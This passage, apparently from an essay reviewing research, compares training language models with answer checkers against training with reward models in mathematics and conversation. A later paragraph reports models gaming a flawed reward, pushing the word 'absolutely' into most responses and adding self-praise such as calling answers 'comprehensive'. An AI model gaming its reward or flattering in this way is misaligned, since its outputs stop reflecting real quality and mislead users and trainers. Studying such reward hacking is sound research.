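In these experiments, open-ended tasks get an equal share of the training, which they usually lack in comparisons of commercial models. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same number of prompts and steps in each domain. Mathematics training with a checker raised MATH-500 by 0.13 in log-odds, and chat training with a reward model raised Arena-Hard by 0.88. Log-odds remain a doubtful unit for comparing the two benchmarks, and bias in the judge may inflate the Arena-Hard figure, but these results don't suggest that open-ended tasks are hard to improve with reinforcement learning. Some of the gap between mathematics and writing in commercial models may therefore reflect where companies directed their effort.

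In mathematics, too, training with the reward model produced most of the gain that training with the checker did. Trained on the same competition problems, Math-RM gained 7.2 points on MATH-500 without using any reference answers, compared with 8.2 for Math-RLVR. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning.

The quality of the reward model mattered more. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the fine-tuned thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B with three different reward models, keeping the prompts and algorithm the same. Its chat average rose from 11.5 to 14.8 with ArmoRM, the weakest of the three, to 35.4 with their usual reward model, and to 39.0 with a newer version of the usual one. A researcher who had tried only ArmoRM might have concluded that this kind of training hardly improves conversation.

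A reward that a program can calculate may still be a poor measure of quality. BLEU, for example, scores a response by how much of its wording matches a reference text, so it can score answers to open-ended requests quickly and repeatably. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their models with one that another team had trained from Llama-3.1-8B using BLEU as the reward. That model scored 17.4 on AlpacaEval, while their own model, trained from the same base with a reward model and without thinking, scored 29.8. The teams used different data and settings, but the BLEU-trained model probably scored lower because good advice can be worded in many ways. Wei's criteria account for this by requiring a check to match a solution's real quality closely as well as to be fast.

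Checkers may still have an advantage in longer training because they are less prone to reward hacking. To see how quickly a model exploits a flawed reward, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The share of responses containing the word rose from 1% to 96% within 70 steps for the thinking model, and reached 95% by step 100 for its twin. Training with the unaltered reward model had similar but milder effects. The share of responses containing self-praise, such as announcing a "comprehensive" answer, rose by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for its twin.

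In these short runs, a good reward model worked about as well as a checker in mathematics and much better in conversation. To test whether checkability matters in longer training, researchers would have to continue Math-RLVR and Chat-RM for as long as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, then have people judge the letters.
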